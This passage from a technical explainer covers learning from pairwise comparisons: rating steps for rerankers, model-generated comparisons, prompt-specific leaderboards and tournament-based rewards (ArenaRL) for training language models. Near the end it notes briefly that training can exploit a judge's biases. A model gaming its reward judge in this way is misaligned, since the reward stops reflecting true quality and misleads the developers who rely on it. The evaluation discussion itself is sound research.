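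The new measure might be biased towards models trained on the preferences of other language models. To check this, Schmidt and colleagues had people grade documents without knowing which reranker had chosen them. In 66 contests, the new measure favoured a ZeroEntropy model, the benchmark labels favoured its rival, and the graders reached a verdict. The graders sided with the ZeroEntropy model in 52 of these contests (79%), which is good evidence that the benchmark labels underrate these models. The 79% covers only contests where the two measures disagreed, so it is not a general win rate.

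The model trained on the ratings can also be as small as a linear function. If the items are sentences, the function can predict their ratings from a language model's internal activations. Such a *utility probe* tests whether the activations contain information about the preferences. But with 4,096 activations and 500 items, a linear function can usually match every training rating exactly, even if the ratings are random, so only accurate predictions for held-out items are evidence of this information. Even those don't show that the language model uses the information when it chooses.

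### What the rating step gains and loses

Pipitone and colleagues did not compare their method with training a reranker directly on the same 400 comparisons per query, so their results don't show whether the rating step helped.

In principle, the rating step cannot add information. If the true score is a weighted sum of features, fitting the weights to the ratings gives almost the same answer as fitting them to the comparisons. This requires enough comparisons and a regression that accounts for how precise the ratings are and how their errors are correlated.

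Neural networks may still learn more easily from ratings. If a document wins five of its eight comparisons, its rating gives the network one target instead of eight conflicting labels. A finite rating also limits how far training should push a score, whereas repeated training on the same win can keep widening the gap between two scores. A reranker trained on ratings can read each of the 100 documents once per pass through the data, while training on 400 separate pairs takes 800 document reads unless the software computes all the scores for a query together and reuses them.

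The main information lost is how uncertain each rating is. Ordinary squared error gives a rating based on two comparisons as much influence as one based on 200. Penalised ratings also shrink more when there is less evidence. With $\lambda=1$, an item with a true score of 1 gets an average rating of about 0.5 after 4 comparisons and 0.9 after 36. If popular items are compared more often, a model trained on these ratings may learn to give good but obscure items lower scores. Giving every item the same number of comparisons, as Pipitone and colleagues did, avoids most of this.

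*LCES* (2025) supports learning from comparisons directly. It scored essays using comparisons made by GPT-4o. RankNet, a neural network trained on the comparisons, agreed with the correct grades better than Bradley-Terry or Elo ratings did, at every amount of data from 50 to 10,000 comparisons. Fifty comparisons can give at most 100 essays a rating based on any evidence, so a network that shares information between essays has an obvious advantage. *LCES* did not train a second model on the ratings, but its results suggest that ratings from sparse comparisons would be poor training targets.

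Rating each query separately also loses the level of quality. Pipitone and colleagues make the ratings for every query average zero, so 100 useless documents have the same average as 100 excellent ones. Schmidt and colleagues correct this by having a language model answer five yes-or-no questions about each document, ranging from whether it is on topic to whether it treats the topic in depth. For document $i$ and query $q$, the probability of passing question $c$ is

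$$\sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau_q s_i+\alpha_q-\beta_c)\big).$$

Here $\beta_c$ is the question's difficulty and $\gamma_c$ measures how sharply the question separates good documents from bad ones. Both are the same for every query. Fitting the model then gives the shift $\alpha_q$ and the stretch $\tau_q$ that put each query's ratings $s_i$ on a common scale without changing the order of its documents. The correlation between a query's average score and the average grade people gave its documents rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The same method could help set a common cutoff for language-model answers to different prompts.

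Rating items before training the model is worthwhile when each training item can be compared several times and the final model has to score new items quickly. With one comparison per item, the method reduces to the win-or-loss classifier described earlier.

### Letting a model make the comparisons

The same project also shows how a learned model can supply missing comparisons. The three larger language models judged about 112,000 pairs in the first round, and the smaller model, trained on their judgments, produced nearly 45 million comparisons, enough to rate every candidate document. Most of these documents never appeared in a pair that the larger models judged.

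Fitting ratings to a learned model's predictions helps only if the model takes both items as input together. If it scores each item separately and predicts the winner from the difference, fitting Bradley-Terry ratings to its predictions just returns those scores. Fitting them to winners drawn at random from the predicted probabilities is worse, because the sampling adds noise. A model that compares two documents directly can detect that one answers a question and the other only mentions it, and the rating step then combines many such comparisons into one score per document.

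Generated comparisons are not independent evidence, however. Suppose each one estimates the gap between an item and a known opponent with an error variance of 1 in log odds. Of this, 0.8 is different for every opponent, and 0.2 comes from a mistake about the item itself, such as overrating its confident tone. The variance of the item's rating after $m$ comparisons is

$$0.2+\frac{0.8}{m},$$

which is 0.30 after 8 comparisons and 0.21 after 100. A rating system that treated the errors as independent would report a variance of 0.01 after 100.

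When human and generated comparisons are mixed, the total weight of the generated ones therefore needs a limit. With a shared error variance of 0.2, they should count for no more than $4/0.2=20$ human comparisons between evenly matched items, however many the model makes. In effect, they act as a prediction that human comparisons can correct, as in the first method.

Using a model to generate comparisons makes sense for a fixed collection of items when the model is clearly better at comparing items than at scoring them separately. One should check this on pairs that people have judged. If the model's separate scores predict those judgements as well as its comparisons do, using the scores directly takes less compute.

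### A leaderboard for every prompt

Chatbot Arena's ratings describe how well language models perform on average, but the best model for writing a story may not be the best for mathematics. A separate leaderboard for each kind of task would need a lot of votes. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a stable ranking for the database language SQL takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of the Arena's prompts involve SQL, so the site would have to collect between 500,000 and 830,000 votes in total.

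They instead trained a language model to read a prompt $z$ and output a Bradley-Terry rating for each of 130 models. The chance that model $b$ beats model $a$ is

$$P(b\text{ over }a\mid z)=\sigma\big(\theta_b(z)-\theta_a(z)\big),$$

and training minimises the usual log-loss. If the ratings were the same for every prompt, this would be the ordinary leaderboard. Because they depend on the prompt, votes on one question about databases can change the predicted ratings for another.

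The largest version had 7 billion parameters, and training used up to 1.5 million votes. On 41,507 held-out votes, the best version's improvement over the ordinary leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's own improvement over even odds. But Tang and colleagues found in tests on Arena votes that the ordinary leaderboard is only slightly better than even odds.

Frick and colleagues also sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted rating. In January 2025, their best router scored 1389 on the Arena, 25 points above the best single model it could choose, which corresponds to winning about 54% of comparisons against that model. When each system was judged on its weakest category, the router's lead was 51 points, which corresponds to winning about 57%. The best overall score came from a version with 1.5 billion parameters. Frick and colleagues attribute this to chance, since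 larger versions otherwise tended to do better.

To make a leaderboard for a particular user, they take the user's past prompts, predict the win probabilities for every pair of models, and fit one set of ratings to these generated comparisons. In their tests on Chinese and mathematical prompts, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to get close to the ranking from real votes, without anyone voting on those prompts.

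One version also uses the Arena's "both bad" votes. It adds a hypothetical bad model with a fixed score of zero, and treats a "both bad" vote as more likely when both real models score low. This gives the scale a meaningful zero, which ordinary comparisons cannot provide.

The method transfers information between prompts but not between the models it rates. It has a separate output for each rated model, so a new model has no useful rating until people have voted on it and the system has been retrained. By contrast, a reward model can score an answer from any source, but it needs the answer as input.

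With fewer votes, one can group the prompts into tasks and rate the models on each. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) warns that pooling all tasks reduces variance but hides the differences between tasks. It assumes that a few shared patterns explain the ratings on every task. For 130 models and 50 tasks, separate ratings require 6,500 numbers, while three shared patterns require about 540. Prompt-to-Leaderboard is worth the extra resources when a site has hundreds of thousands of votes on varied prompts and the differences between models matter for individual requests.

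### Tournaments as rewards

Stored ratings cannot train a language model, because every new answer starts at the default rating. In a tournament, a learned judge instead compares the new answers with each other as soon as the language model writes them, and each answer's result becomes its reward.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) developed this approach for tasks with no single right answer, such as planning a trip. When a judge scores answers separately, good ones tend to get similar scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9. In one example from the paper's training runs, the random variation in the judge's scores was about as large as the differences between answers, and GRPO then magnifies that noise.

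They tried five tournament formats with groups of eight answers. A round robin compares every pair of answers. The anchor format compares each answer with one reference answer, which the language model writes by always choosing the most likely next word. Seeded knockout starts with the anchor format, uses the results to keep strong answers apart in the early rounds, and then eliminates the loser of each match. The table shows how often the trained models' answers to travel questions beat a fixed set of reference answers. Before this training, the figure was 16.4%.

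| Format | Comparisons for $N$ answers | For 8 answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | $N-1$ | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | $\tfrac N2\log_2N$ | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | $2N-2$ | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | $2N-2$ | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | $N(N-1)/2$ | 28 | 32.9% |

The judge sees each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first answer. Seeded knockout therefore needs 28 judgements for eight answers, compared with 8 for scoring them separately and 56 for a round robin. The knockout came within half a percentage point of the round robin with half as many judgements. For 16 answers, it would need a quarter as many comparisons as the round robin.

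In the main experiments, seeded knockout had a win rate of 41.8% on travel questions, compared with 16.4% for GRPO with separate scores. On research tasks, the win rates were 64.3% and 25.2%, counting only the cases where the model finished with a valid answer. The tournament-trained model finished with a valid answer 99% of the time, and the GRPO model only 17%. On writing benchmarks, the average score was 80.3 for tournaments and 73.6 for GRPO.

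These are large gains, but the tournament format may not explain all of them. The tournament judge also read each answer's reasoning and tool use, while the judge for the GRPO runs saw only the final answer. A fairer test would show both judges the same information and have them make the same number of judgements, for example by averaging several separate scores for each answer.

The tournament also magnifies noise. Zhang and colleagues convert the final ranking into evenly spaced rewards, from 1 for the best answer to 0 for the worst, and then standardise them. With eight answers, the best always ends at about 1.5 and the worst at about −1.5, even if all eight are equally good and the ranking is random. Penalised Bradley-Terry ratings of the same comparisons would stay close together if the judge's choices showed no consistent differences, but training would have to avoid dividing them by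 their standard deviation to keep that benefit.

Other systems make different compromises. According to Zhang and colleagues, Writing-Zero compares each answer with a randomly chosen reference and gives only a positive or negative reward, while Pref-GRPO trains image generators using win rates from all the pairs.

All of these methods depend on the judge, and training can exploit the judge's biases, as it can with any reward model. Language models also judged the ArenaRL tests described here, so the win rates could partly reflect biases shared by the training and test judges. Having people compare the answers would test for this.

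Tournaments are most useful when no program can check the answers and a judge compares them much more reliably than it scores them. Developers can test the judge before training by having it score and compare the same groups of answers twice. If separate scores, averaged over the same number of judgements, give rankings as repeatable as the tournament's, the tournament isn't worth the extra resources.
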